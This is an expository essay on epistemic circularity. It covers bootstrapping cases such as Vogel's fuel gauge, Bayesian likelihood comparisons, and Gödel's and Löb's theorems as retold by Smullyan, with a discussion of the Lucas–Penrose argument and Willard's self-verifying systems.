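It is tempting to be lenient about perception, because there is nothing to replace it with. Jonathan Vogel's *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000) removes this temptation by applying the same kind of reasoning to a fuel gauge. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, retells the case. Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has no reason to think that it is reliable. She can't see into the tank and doesn't remember whether she filled it recently. She nevertheless believes whatever the gauge shows, and reasons as follows:

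1. She sees that the gauge reads "full".
2. Because of the reading, she believes that the tank is full.
3. She puts the two together: the gauge reads "full" and the tank is full.
4. She infers that the gauge is right today.
5. She does the same on each of the next nine days, whatever the gauge reads.
6. She notes that the gauge has been right ten times out of ten, and concludes that it is reliable.

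Roxanne has used only her eyesight, the gauge, deduction and induction, all of which are reliable. If knowledge requires only a reliable process, she now knows that her gauge is reliable. But it seems obvious that she has learned nothing about the gauge except what it read on ten days. Vogel concluded that reliabilism must be wrong.

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that every theory that rejects the KR principle faces the same problem. If Roxanne can learn from the gauge that her tank is full without knowing that the gauge is reliable, she needs only simple logic and induction to conclude that it is reliable. Cohen calls what she seems to gain "easy knowledge". A few philosophers, including James Van Cleve, have accepted such knowledge to avoid scepticism. Most have tried to find a mistake in Roxanne's reasoning.

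### A test that could not fail

Roxanne would have recorded a success whatever the gauge read. Even a gauge stuck at "full" would have had a perfect record. Michael Titelbaum called such an inquiry a "no-lose" investigation and proposed that nobody can gain justification from one.

Bondy (2011), in *Against epistemic circularity*, makes a similar point about someone with a heavy cold who sniffs the milk to see whether it has gone off. The milk would smell the same to them either way, so the lack of a sour smell is no reason to think it is good. Bondy thinks Alston's argument for perception fails for the same reason, since a track record built from a source's own outputs would look just as good if the source were unreliable.

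This may prove too much. Most people think seeing a tree is a reason to believe it is there, even though it would look the same in a perfect hallucination. Bondy also has an argument that reliabilists should find harder to dismiss. Judging sources by their own outputs is itself an unreliable method, because many unreliable sources can produce perfect records for themselves. A reliabilist could describe Roxanne's method more narrowly, as judging *reliable* gauges by their own outputs, which never leads to a false conclusion. But the broader description seems fairer, because she would have done the same with a broken gauge.

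Roxanne's procedure as a whole is therefore flawed, but it is still unclear which step is to blame. Barnett argues that once she is allowed to believe the readings, there is no good reason to reject any of her later steps. If the tank is full and the gauge reads "full", then the gauge is right. A gauge that gave one of five possible readings at random would be right ten days in a row only about once in ten million times. So if Roxanne is entitled to believe that the gauge has been right ten times, she can hardly remain undecided about whether it is reliable.

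Some circular tests can fail. Barnett imagines an island where knights always answer questions correctly and fools answer at random. A visitor who thinks a stranger is equally likely to be a knight or a fool asks him whether he is a knight. A knight would certainly say yes, while a fool would say yes half the time. So if the stranger says yes, the probability that he is a knight rises from 1/2 to 2/3. His answer is weak evidence that he is a knight, even though it comes from him.

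Suppose there are also knaves, who always answer falsely, and the visitor thinks the stranger is equally likely to be a knight, a knave or a fool. A knave would also say that he was a knight. If the stranger says he is a knight, there is a 2/5 chance that he is one, a 2/5 chance that he is a knave and a 1/5 chance that he is a fool. The chance that his next answer will be correct is 1/2, the same as before he spoke.

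Descartes tried to establish by reasoning that his clearest reasoning could be trusted. Keith DeRose defended him by pointing out that people can discover that a faculty is unreliable by using it, so if they don't, that is some evidence that it is reliable. Barnett replies that Descartes was worried that a demon had made his reason systematically wrong, in which case he might well have reached the same favourable conclusion about it.

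### An argument that persuades no doubter

Perhaps the only fault of epistemically circular arguments is that they are bad at persuading people. Alston agrees that they can't persuade someone who completely distrusts the source, because that person won't accept the premises. But they may help someone who trusts their senses in practice and wonders whether they have any reason to. Michael Bergmann similarly thinks that epistemic circularity is harmful only when a person doubts the source or ought to doubt it. In his example, a juror who doubts a witness called Hank is satisfied when another juror mentions overhearing Hank claim to be trustworthy. This is absurd, because someone who doubts Hank should also doubt what he says about himself.

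This explains why a track record for perception will not convince a sceptic. But as Guido Melchior notes, Vogel introduced bootstrapping as a way of reasoning, not of arguing with someone. Roxanne isn't trying to persuade anyone, and she doesn't start out doubting the gauge. She doesn't know whether it is reliable, and it still seems wrong that she could find out from its own readings. One could say she should have had doubts, but then her mistake was to trust the gauge in the first place.

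### Trust already presupposed

Barnett thinks this was her mistake. Roxanne had no reason to think the gauge was reliable, so she was not entitled to believe on the first day that her tank was full. Using the readings to judge the gauge was unjustified, but no more so than using them to decide that she had enough fuel to drive home.

She shouldn't ignore the readings either, since the gauge may well be reliable. Barnett argues that her confidence in a reading should normally equal the gauge's *expected reliability*, which is the average of the accuracies it might have, weighted by how probable each one is. For example, if a source is equally likely to be 100% or 50% accurate, its expected reliability is 75%. If it then reports something that was as likely to be true as false, one should be 75% confident in the report.

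This also deals with people who bootstrap from a source they already know to be reliable. Barnett adapts an example from Jonathan Weisberg, in which Charles knows that his barometer is reliable but not whether it is perfect. He thinks it equally likely to be 95% or 100% accurate. He treats every reading as certain, so after a hundred days he believes that the barometer has never been wrong and concludes that it is perfect. A rule against trusting unverified sources would not stop him. But he should have been only 97.5% confident in each reading, and with that confidence he could not have established that the barometer had never been wrong.

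This seems to be the best explanation of what is wrong in the gauge cases, but what it implies about a person's own mind is less clear. If people needed a prior reason to trust their own perception, memory and reasoning, it is hard to see where they could get one. Barnett suggests that they do not need one, because a person's own faculties are not like outside sources. If so, people could also use their faculties to verify those same faculties. Barnett only sketches this view, and Reid would have rejected it. Reid thought that using reason to show that reason can be trusted was as ridiculous as asking a man whose honesty is in question whether he is honest.

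In 2010, Stewart Cohen proposed that people can know that their senses are reliable without using them. Without looking at anything, a person can suppose that a wall looks red and infer, under that supposition, that it is red. They can then drop the supposition and conclude that if the wall looks red, it is red. Van Cleve objects that a rule that lets people believe a wall is red when it looks red applies only when it actually looks red to them, not when they merely suppose that it does.

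### Not knowing how one knows

In a more recent proposal, Michael Cohen, who also wrote about the two teachers, allows that Roxanne can know her tank is full and places the mistake later in her reasoning. He argues in *Perfect‐Recall and Bootstrapping Reasoning* (*Theoria*, 2025) that bootstrapping misapplies a principle called perfect recall. Under this principle, if someone knows in advance that an event would make something true, then once the event has happened, they know that it is true.

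Despite its name, the principle can fail even if nobody forgets anything. *Dynamic Introspection* (Cohen 2021) gives the example of Lois Lane, who knows that any day on which she meets Superman is special. She meets Clark Kent but doesn't realise that he is Superman, so she doesn't know that today is special.

Cohen's main example is a woman called Noor, who looks at a village clock tower and sees that it is noon. She already knows that the clock's mechanism is either always right or never right, and that if she learns the time by looking at an ordinary clock, its mechanism must be working. So it seems that she can conclude from one glance that the mechanism works. But suppose that whenever a clock in this village is broken, somebody sits inside the tower and moves the hands to the right time. Noor might then learn the time from a broken clock. The clock she is looking at is in fact an ordinary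 one, but unless she can rule out the other possibility, she can't conclude anything about the mechanism. She knows what time it is, and may even know that she knows, but she doesn't know how she knows. Similarly, a friend might have hacked Roxanne's dashboard so that it always shows the right amount of fuel.

This is a good reason not to draw conclusions about the mechanism that produces a display. But Roxanne could reason without mentioning the mechanism. If she knows that the tank is full and sees that the needle points to "full", it follows that the needle is in the right place, whether the gauge or her friend put it there. After ten days, she could still conclude that the needle is a good guide to the fuel level, which seems just as bad. Cohen's analysis also covers only knowledge, not people who become more confident in a source without claiming to know that it is reliable. He does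 not mean it to replace other solutions, and the 2025 article claims only to explain "some aspects" of bootstrapping.

### What an independent check adds

We can calculate how much evidence different kinds of check provide. Suppose that Roxanne's gauge shows only whether the tank is more or less than half full, and that each is equally likely on any given day. She thinks there is a 0.5 probability that the gauge is 95% accurate and a 0.5 probability that it is no better than a coin toss. The strength of a piece of evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is its probability if the gauge is accurate divided by its probability if the gauge is not. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

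If Roxanne compares the gauge with beliefs she took from it, the beliefs are certain to match the gauge whether or not the gauge is accurate. The likelihood ratio is 1 each time, so after ten agreements the probability that the gauge is accurate is still 0.5.

Suppose she uses a dipstick that is 90% accurate and whose errors are independent of the gauge's. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong. If the gauge is 95% accurate, they agree with probability 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86. If the gauge is no better than a coin toss, they agree with probability 0.50. Ten agreements therefore have a likelihood ratio of (0.86/0.50)¹⁰, or about 227, and raise the probability that the gauge is accurate to about 0.996. The dipstick is less accurate than a good gauge, but this hardly matters because its errors are independent.

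Finally, suppose that a garage attendant reads the dipstick for her, but on 80% of days he skips it and repeats the gauge's reading instead. She doesn't know which days these are. If the gauge is accurate, the probability of agreement is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.86 = 0.972, and if not, it is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.90. Ten agreements now have a likelihood ratio of only about 2.2.

| What Roxanne compares the gauge with | Chance of agreement if the gauge is 95% accurate | Chance of agreement if it is 50% accurate | Likelihood ratio after ten agreements | Probability that the gauge is 95% accurate |
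|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs taken from the gauge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| An independent dipstick | 0.86 | 0.50 | 227 | 0.996 |
| A dipstick report that copies the gauge 80% of the time | 0.972 | 0.90 | 2.2 | 0.68 |

About seventy agreements between the attendant and the gauge would provide as much evidence as ten between the independent dipstick and the gauge. If Roxanne did not know that the attendant was copying, she would greatly overestimate how much she had learned from him.

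Roxanne's bootstrapping goes wrong because she treats the gauge's readings as facts about the tank, and so relies on evidence she does not have. On the same numbers, if she knew that the gauge had been right ten times, she could be 99.8% confident that it was accurate. But the readings alone justify only about 30% confidence that it has been right all ten times, because even a 95% accurate gauge often makes a mistake in ten days.

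It is harder to say what the evidence is when the source is a person's own senses. Someone who sees a goldfinch might have the evidence that there is a goldfinch, or only that there seems to be one. If the evidence is only that there seems to be one, counting successes without taking a second look is as worthless as Roxanne's procedure. If the evidence is that there is a goldfinch, Alston's argument looks much better. The calculation can't settle this, because one has to decide what the evidence is before doing it.

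### Checks within one mind

Copying makes disagreements rarer but doesn't weaken the evidence they provide. If the attendant's report contradicts the gauge, he can't have copied the gauge that day, so the disagreement is exactly as informative as one between the gauge and the independent dipstick. In either case, a single disagreement at the start would lower the probability that the gauge is accurate from 0.5 to about 0.22.

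A mind can therefore discover a lot about its own mistakes. A stick half under water looks bent but feels straight, so either sight or touch must be wrong. Someone who expects another stair in the dark but steps onto level floor learns that they were wrong. Even Alston's imagined track record is better than Roxanne's in one respect. It includes some false beliefs, which could be discovered only because a later observation contradicted an earlier one.

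Some philosophers oppose a complete ban on using a source to assess itself. Steup (2013), in *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?*, thinks it would be dogmatic to trust a witness merely because he says he is reliable. But Steup argues that if the witness gives a long and detailed account, it can be reasonable to use that account critically to judge how reliable he is. A long account gives a liar many opportunities to contradict himself. *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) likewise argues for fairly modest restrictions on bootstrapping, drawn from an older debate in the philosophy of science.

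However, a lack of contradictions can't rule out consistent error. Suppose the gauge is wrong 95% of the time and the dipstick is wrong 90% of the time, because somebody has reversed the markings on both. The probability that they agree is then 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.90, which is again 0.86. So their agreement doesn't show whether they are both usually right or both usually wrong. If Roxanne thought these two possibilities equally likely at the start, she should still think so after a thousand agreements. She has good reason to think that two reversed scales are unlikely, but she didn't get it from comparing the gauge with the dipstick.

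How much a mind can learn by checking its faculties against one another depends on how independent they are. Sight and touch are fairly independent because different things interfere with them, such as darkness with sight and cold fingers with touch. If a table both looks and feels square, it would be quite a coincidence for both senses to be wrong. Some philosophers argue on similar grounds that the reliability of perception best explains why our experiences fit together so well.

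Barnett doubts that this argument can be extended to memory and reasoning. People have to remember their past memories to judge whether they have fitted together, and they have to reason to infer that a faculty is reliable because this best explains its results. They can test their memory against a diary, which is a real check because the diary might contradict it. But they still have to remember what the words mean, and that they wrote the entries at the time. Reasoning is even harder to check independently. Someone who adds up a column of figures from top to bottom and then from bottom to top may catch a slip, but not a mistaken belief about the sum of seven and eight, because they would make the same mistake both times.

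Comparing sight with touch also takes memory and reasoning, since one has to remember both results and judge whether they conflict. A systematic fault in memory or reasoning could affect every comparison. Asking someone else to check one's arithmetic helps, particularly if they learned it from a different teacher, but one still has to hear and understand their answer and work out whether it agrees with one's own.

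## What a reasoner that works by proof can prove about itself

The limits of self-checking are easier to establish for a reasoner that works by mathematical proof, because logicians can write down every axiom and rule it uses and work out exactly what follows from them. They can also ask whether the reasoner can use those axioms and rules to prove that they never lead to a falsehood. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that, for a large class of systems, it cannot prove even the weaker claim that they never lead to a contradiction.

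### Four types of reasoner

In *Forever Undecided* (1987), the logician Raymond Smullyan retells Gödel's results as puzzles about people who think about their own beliefs. He writes that a reasoner believes a sentence where a logician would write that a system proves it. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, quotes him as calling this "a complete parallelism". A result about reasoners also holds for systems that meet the same conditions.

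Smullyan distinguishes four types of reasoner. Each type meets all the conditions of the types before it and adds one of its own.

| Type | What a reasoner of this type does | What a system of this type does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Believes every tautology, and believes q whenever it believes p and "if p then q" | Proves every tautology, and proves q whenever it proves p and "if p then q" |
| 2 | Believes that its beliefs are closed under inference in this way | Proves that its theorems are closed under inference in this way |
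| 3 | Whenever it believes p, believes that it believes p | Whenever it proves p, proves that p is provable |
| 4 | Believes that it is always aware of its beliefs in this way | Proves that whatever is provable is provably provable |

Even type 1 is an idealisation, because there are infinitely many tautologies (statements true by their logical form alone, like "it is raining or it is not") and a type 1 reasoner would have to live forever to work through them all. There is no need for a type 5, since a type 4 reasoner already believes that it is of type 4 and can therefore prove about itself whatever an outsider can prove about all such reasoners by simple logic.

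The conditions for types 3 and 4 resemble the KK principle, which is doubtful for people judging the height of a distant tree. The conditions are much less doubtful for a system of proof, because a proof is a finite object that anyone can check mechanically. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, a set of axioms for the whole numbers. Its sentences are about numbers, but Gödel gave every sentence and every proof a code number, so the claim that a given sentence has a proof can be written as a statement of arithmetic. Wolfgang Schwarz's lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explain why Peano arithmetic meets all the conditions. For type 2, for example, one can put a proof of p and a proof of "if p then q" one after the other and add q as the last line, which gives a proof of q. The proof for type 4 is laborious and takes about a dozen pages.

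### A visitor who thinks she is never wrong

Smullyan's puzzles take place on an island where knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and every native is one or the other. A native tells a visitor, "You will never believe that I am a knight." The visitor is a type 1 reasoner who believes the rules of the island. She is also what Smullyan calls conceited, which means that for every claim p, she believes that if she believes p, then p is true. She reasons as follows:

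1. If he is a knave, what he said is false, so I will come to believe that he is a knight.
2. Whatever I believe is true, so in that case he is a knight.
3. He can't be both, so he is not a knave. He is a knight.

She now believes he is a knight, which he said she would never believe. So he is a knave, and she has a false belief because she was sure she had none.

Suppose instead that the visitor is always accurate but has no view on whether she is. She can take the first step but not the second, so she never concludes that he is a knight. Someone who is no better at logic but knows that she is accurate can take the second step and conclude that he is a knight.

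A conceited visitor could avoid trouble by ceasing to believe the rules of the island, but Peano arithmetic can't avoid it in the same way. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G for which Peano arithmetic proves that G is true if and only if the system does not prove G. This equivalence follows from ordinary facts about numbers, so one can't reject it without rejecting arithmetic.

The same method produces many other self-referential sentences. Smullyan calls a reasoner reflexive if, for every claim A, there is a sentence S that the reasoner believes is equivalent to "If I believe S, then A." Peano arithmetic is reflexive in this sense.

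### Löb's theorem

In 1955 Martin Löb proved a theorem about trusting oneself on a single claim, rather than on everything, as the conceited visitor did. In Smullyan's version, a reflexive reasoner of type 4 that believes "if I believe A, then A" will believe A.

In Smullyan's example, a patient with rheumatism is considering the island's mineral baths. Her doctor tells her that the cure is largely psychological, and that it will work if she believes it will. She trusts the doctor, but this doesn't seem to help, because she has no evidence that she will ever believe the cure will work. But if she is reflexive and of type 4, she can reason her way to that belief. Let A be the claim that the cure will work.

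| Step | What she believes | What the step uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S is true if and only if, if I believe S, then A | A self-referential sentence |
| 2 | If I believe S, I will believe "if I believe S, then A" | Step 1, awareness of her own beliefs, and awareness that they are closed under inference |
| 3 | If I believe S, I will believe that I believe S | Awareness of that awareness (type 4) |
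| 4 | If I believe S, I will believe A | Steps 2 and 3, and awareness that her beliefs are closed under inference |
| 5 | If I believe A, then A | What the doctor told her |
| 6 | If I believe S, then A | Steps 4 and 5, and closure under inference |
| 7 | S | Steps 1 and 6, and closure under inference |
| 8 | I believe S | Step 7 and awareness of her own beliefs |
| 9 | A | Steps 6 and 8, and closure under inference |

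Step 2 is the hardest to follow. By step 1, she believes that S implies "if I believe S, then A", and she knows that she believes this. She also knows that she draws the conclusions that follow from her beliefs. So she can predict that if she came to believe S, she would also believe "if I believe S, then A".

Schwarz compares Löb's argument with a well-known paradox. Consider the sentence "If this sentence is true, Santa Claus exists." Suppose the sentence is true. Then Santa Claus exists if it is true, and we have supposed that it is, so he exists. This shows that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists. But that is the sentence itself, so the sentence is true. Therefore Santa Claus exists. The same steps could prove anything. Löb's argument has "I believe S" in place of "S is true", and believing something does not normally make it true. The reasoner needs step 5 to get from belief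 to truth, so the argument reaches A only if the reasoner already trusts itself about A.

Smullyan calls a reasoner modest if it believes "if I believe A, then A" only for claims A that it believes. By Löb's theorem, every reflexive reasoner of type 4 is modest. Such a reasoner trusts itself only about the conclusions it reaches, and that trust is trivial because "if I believe A, then A" follows from A alone.

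A reasoner can be modest in this sense without being cautious. The patient becomes confident of a cure on very little evidence. If her doctor was right, she will recover, so her confidence does no harm. But if she believed "if I believe that 1 + 1 = 3, then 1 + 1 = 3", the same nine steps would lead her to believe that 1 + 1 = 3.

### Believing oneself consistent

"I will never believe a contradiction" is logically equivalent to "If I believe a contradiction, then that contradiction is true", because no contradiction is true. This is step 5 with a contradiction in place of A. So by Löb's theorem, a reflexive type 4 reasoner who believes even this claim, which sounds much weaker than "everything I believe is true", will believe a contradiction.

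Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the version of this result for formal systems: a consistent system with enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Gödel proved it more than twenty years before Löb's theorem. His proof uses a sentence G, which has the same role as the native's remark that the visitor will never believe the native is a knight.

A conceited reasoner accepts step 5 for every claim, so if it is reflexive and of type 4, it will believe everything, including contradictions. A reflexive reasoner of type 4 that is always accurate therefore cannot believe that it is, even though the belief would have been true up to the moment the reasoner formed it. The equivalent of conceit in a system is proving the whole soundness schema, meaning every statement of the form "if this system proves A, then A".

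Everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent type 1 reasoner believes every claim. If a reasoner believes that there is even one claim it will never believe, it can therefore infer that it is consistent. A consistent, reflexive reasoner of type 4 can't believe that it is consistent, so it also can't believe of any claim, even "1 + 1 = 3", that it will never believe that claim.

A reasoner runs into the same trouble even if it believes only that more of its beliefs are right than wrong. An inconsistent type 1 reasoner believes every claim and its negation, so it can't be right more often than wrong. The reasoner could therefore infer that it was consistent, and would then become inconsistent.

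The reasoner can work out these limits for itself. Smullyan shows that it will believe the statement "I am consistent if and only if I never believe that I am consistent." If it is inconsistent, it believes everything, including that it is consistent. If it believes that it is consistent, it is inconsistent by Löb's theorem. The reasoner can follow both halves of this argument, but it can't tell from them whether it is consistent.

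### Being consistent and proving it

An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including the one that states its own consistency. Smullyan says that trusting a system because it proves its own consistency would be as foolish as trusting someone because he claims always to tell the truth. The person's claim is just uninformative, but any system of the kind Gödel studied that proves its own consistency is inconsistent.

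A consistent system can also prove that it is inconsistent. One example is Peano arithmetic with the added axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". If Peano arithmetic is consistent, this extended system is too. Otherwise, Peano arithmetic could prove the new axiom false and so prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem it can't do. But according to the new axiom, the axioms of Peano arithmetic lead to a contradiction. The extended system includes those axioms, so it proves that its own axioms lead to a contradiction too.

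The system cannot discover its mistake by checking numbers one at a time. It proves that some number is the code of a proof of a contradiction. It can also check 0, 1, 2 and so on, and prove of each that it is not such a code, but no finite number of these results contradicts the claim that some number is. Smullyan compares this to a cheque marked "payable at some bank" in a universe with infinitely many banks. Every bank refuses it, but however many the holder has tried, the person who wrote it can say there are more to try.

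| System | Is it consistent? | Does it prove its own consistency? | Does it prove its own inconsistency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peano arithmetic | Yes | No | No |
| Peano arithmetic plus "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" | Yes | No | Yes |
| Any inconsistent system with enough arithmetic | No | Yes | Yes |

Smullyan calls a reasoner stable if, whenever it believes that it believes something, it does believe it. The extended system is unstable, because it proves that a contradiction is provable but doesn't prove the contradiction. If a stable reasoner believed that it was inconsistent, it would believe a contradiction, and so would be inconsistent. So a consistent, stable, reflexive reasoner of type 4 can't believe either that it is consistent or that it is inconsistent, and stays "forever undecided" about its consistency. Peano arithmetic is in this position, because everything it proves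 is true.

A system that proves its own inconsistency is unsound, meaning that not everything it proves is true. Either it is inconsistent, or it is consistent and has proved something false. But much of what it proves may still be true. The extended system proves everything that Peano arithmetic proves, including every correct sum. If it proves that all numbers have some property that can be checked by calculation, then they all do, because the system could also prove that any exception lacked the property, and would then contradict itself.

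### From "cannot prove" to "cannot know"

Smullyan calls it "sheer nonsense" to conclude from Gödel's theorem, as a popular writer he quotes did, that we can never know that arithmetic is consistent. If Peano arithmetic had proved its own consistency, that would be no reason to trust the system, since an inconsistent system would also prove its own consistency. So the lack of such a proof is no reason to doubt the system.

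The theorem is about what a particular system can prove, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* emphasises, and mathematicians can use other systems. For example, a short proof shows that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Its axioms are true of the whole numbers, and its rules lead only from truths to truths, so all its theorems are true and none of them is a contradiction. Peano arithmetic can't carry out this proof because it can't define truth for its own sentences, but a richer system can.

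A consistency proof in a richer system won't convince somebody who doubts arithmetic, because the richer system assumes even more. The mathematician David Hilbert had hoped to prove that powerful mathematical theories are consistent using only weak methods. Gödel's theorem undermined this hope, because if set theory, in which one can formalise most of mathematics, can't prove its own consistency, then no weaker part of set theory can prove it either. Mathematicians may still know that their methods are consistent, but they can't get that knowledge from the secure starting point that Hilbert wanted.

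To apply the theorem to a particular reasoner, one has to show that the reasoner meets the theorem's conditions. The reasoner must have a fixed set of axioms that a mechanical procedure could list. It must know enough arithmetic to reason about its own proofs, which rules out some very weak systems. It must also believe everything that follows logically from its beliefs.

It is unclear whether people meet the first condition, since they change their minds and learn from experience. They certainly don't meet the last, because most people have some contradictory beliefs but don't go on to believe everything. They can therefore be reliable without being consistent, and can say "I am usually right" without having to infer that they never contradict themselves. They can even believe that some of their beliefs are false. Smullyan points out that anyone who believes this must be right, because if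 it were false, all their beliefs would be true, including this one.

Even a computer may know something it cannot prove, unless proof is its only source of knowledge. Gaifman (2000), in *What Gödel's Incompleteness Result Does and Does Not Show*, notes that a computer could also take in information from its environment. It might then have good evidence from experience that its proofs don't lead to contradictions.

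But knowledge has its own paradox, which Schwarz describes. Let K be the sentence "I do not know K." If I knew K, it would be true, and then I would not know it. So I don't know K. But that is what K means, so I have proved K, and I now seem to know it. The argument assumes only that whatever I know is true and that I can come to know things by proving them. Schwarz explains that if we keep ordinary logic and the first assumption, we have to deny that I can come to know K by following its proof. Few people would expect a careful proof to fail to give knowledge, so it isn't safe to assume that a reasoner can know everything it has good grounds for.

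Ahrenbach argues that this kind of problem affects the logics that philosophers and game theorists commonly use to describe ideal agents. In many of them, agents know that whatever they know is true, and are aware of what they know. If one adds a sentence like S, Löb's argument shows that the agents know everything, which is absurd. Ahrenbach thinks the easiest response, leaving such sentences out, is unrealistic because people understand them and game theorists already use a self-referential notion, common knowledge, which amounts to "p is true, and everybody knows this sentence". But common knowledge involves a milder kind of self-reference, and logicians have consistent theories of it. The logics may therefore be good enough for their usual purposes, even if they can't describe an agent who thinks about sentences like S.

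### Whether people have an advantage over computers

Some writers have used Gödel's theorem to argue that people can do mathematics that no computer can. The best known are the philosopher John Lucas, in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose, from 1989. Suppose that a computer could prove exactly what some mathematician can. Its program would amount to a formal system. If that system is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, but the mathematician can supposedly see that it is consistent. So she can do something the computer can't, which contradicts the assumption.

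The weak point is the assumption that she could see that the system is consistent. Gaifman agrees that she should accept this if she thinks her reasoning is free of contradiction and recognises the system as an accurate description of that reasoning. But the system might describe her reasoning accurately without her recognising that it does. Gaifman imagines a program with millions of instructions that produces exactly the theorems people are able to prove. People might believe the program was consistent because a superior being had told them so, or because it had proved every major theorem without a known mistake. Neither reason is a mathematical proof, so the program would still produce everything they could prove. However much time and memory they had, they could not understand the program well enough to prove it consistent, because such a proof would give them a theorem that the program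 doesn't produce.

Cheng (2019) makes a related objection in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*. There is a mechanical procedure that takes any program and finds a true sentence the program does not prove, provided the program's theorems are consistent. Lucas therefore has to know which programs are consistent, and no mechanical procedure can determine this in every case. If one could, a program could use it to list these unproved truths for all the consistent programs. That program would itself be consistent, because everything on the list is true, so the list would have to include a sentence that the program does not produce. This is a contradiction, because the program produces everything on the list.

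If Lucas replied that he can recognise consistent programs in some non-mechanical way, he would be assuming what he was trying to prove. If he instead applied the procedure to every program, consistent or not, his answers would contradict each other. Krajewski (1988), in *Did Gödel prove that we are not machines?*, therefore concludes that the argument begs the question and implies that Lucas is inconsistent.

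The logician William Reinhardt studied models in which a machine knows whatever its program derives. He showed that a truthful machine can't know both which program it is running and that everything it knows is true, though it can know either one alone. Timothy Carlson proved in 2000 that a machine can know that everything it knows is true, and that it is running some program, without knowing which. *A machine that knows its own code* (Alexander, 2013) constructs a machine that knows exactly which program it is running. Its axioms cover logic, arithmetic and awareness of its own knowledge, and they also state which program generates that knowledge. A standard theorem about computation guarantees that some program matches the axioms' description of it. Everything this machine knows is true, but it doesn't know that everything it knows is true.

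Another machine can know both things about the first one. People have the same advantage over Peano arithmetic when they prove it consistent, because they reason about it from outside and with stronger assumptions. A computer with those assumptions could produce the same proof. McCullough (1995), in *Can Humans Escape Gödel?*, points out that Penrose never names a task that people can do and no computer can. Mathematicians also cannot avoid the limit by checking each other's work. Gaifman argues that if each of them follows a program, the whole community amounts to one larger program, to which Gödel's theorem applies.

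Gaifman concludes that self-reflection can never cover all of one's own reasoning. Whittle (2017), in *Proving Unprovability*, thinks this conclusion is too strong, because the theorem applies only to theories that meet conditions that are "far from non-negotiable". Whittle compares the theorem with Alfred Tarski's theorem about truth, which might seem to show that no reasonable language can contain its own word for "true". Philosophers later designed languages that do, by giving up some principles one would expect truth to obey. Whittle does something similar for provability by developing theories that can prove their own consistency. If these theories are reasonable, Gaifman's conclusion holds only for reasoners that meet the theorem's conditions. Whittle's theories would still not help Lucas and Penrose, because a computer could use them too.

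## Weaker claims, weaker systems and proofs from outside

Löb's theorem applies to systems that can form self-referential sentences, verify their own proofs, and prove that their theorems are closed under inference. A reasoner can still establish something about its own soundness if it fails one of these conditions, makes a weaker claim, or relies on a proof from a stronger system.

### An axiom of self-consistency

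The simplest way for a system to prove its own consistency is to have that consistency as an axiom. The logician Stephen Kleene worked out how to write such an axiom using Gödel's technique of self-reference: "No proof of 0 = 1 exists from the other axioms together with this one." By Gödel's theorem, adding this axiom to Peano arithmetic would make it inconsistent. From 1993, Dan Willard looked for systems weak enough to include the axiom without contradiction. *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Willard, 2020) outlines how they work.

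These systems can prove that 3 × 4 = 12, but they give up the ability to prove that every two numbers have a product. This matters because repeated multiplication makes numbers grow very fast. Doubling 2 ten times gives 2,048, which has 12 binary digits, while squaring it ten times gives a number with 1,025. So a system that can always multiply can define, in a few short steps, a number long enough to encode those steps many times over. Gödel's argument needs numbers like this to build a proof that refers to its own code, and a system that can only add doesn't reach them quickly enough.

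Willard's systems also use a restricted proof method called semantic tableau. To prove a sentence, one assumes its negation and breaks this down into simpler cases until each contains a contradiction. The method doesn't use *modus ponens*. Anything provable with that rule also has a tableau proof, but the tableau proof may be vastly longer, and a system with such slow-growing numbers can't prove that it always exists. The system therefore can't prove that its theorems are closed under *modus ponens*, which Löb's argument requires it to do.

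These systems become inconsistent if they take every sentence of the form "p or not p" as an axiom, even though they could already prove all those sentences. The axioms allow a proof of q that is only about as long as the proofs of p and "if p then q" combined, which has nearly the same effect as *modus ponens*. A system with an ordinary method of proof has to give up even more. Results by Pudlák, Solovay and others imply that no natural system of this kind can prove its own consistency if it can prove that every number has a successor.

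Willard's systems lose surprisingly few facts by giving up multiplication. Many theorems of Peano arithmetic state that all numbers have some property that can be checked for any given number by calculation. Willard's systems can prove all of these theorems, in a slightly different language, because their axioms include the principle that any such statement provable in Peano arithmetic is true.

But a system's axiom that it is consistent is no evidence that it is. The evidence is a proof from outside the system that it is consistent if Peano arithmetic is. Willard accepts this, and points out that people believe Peano arithmetic is consistent and can use that belief to confirm that the system is too. The motive for the project is that people seem to need a similar assumption about themselves. Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several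 Results*, finds it hard to see how humans could motivate themselves to think without "at least tentative presumption of their own consistency". That may be true, but a tentative presumption is much weaker than an axiom, because people can drop it when they find that they have contradicted themselves.

Another way to guarantee consistency is to change what counts as a proof. Whittle describes a variant of Peano arithmetic in which a proof counts only if there is no equally short or shorter proof of the opposite conclusion. This variant can prove its own consistency, and if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the two have the same theorems. Whittle objects that this trivialises the question, because the same change would make even Gottlob Frege's contradictory system for the foundations of mathematics consistent. The important question is now whether the new rule ever excludes a proof, and the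 variant can't settle that any better than Peano arithmetic can.

### One derivation at a time

Peano arithmetic has infinitely many axioms, because its induction principle supplies one for each formula. Any one proof uses only finitely many of them, and Peano arithmetic can prove that each finite set of its axioms is consistent. But it can't prove the single statement that all these finite sets are consistent. Any contradiction in Peano arithmetic would have to arise from one of these sets, so proving that statement would amount to proving that Peano arithmetic itself is consistent.

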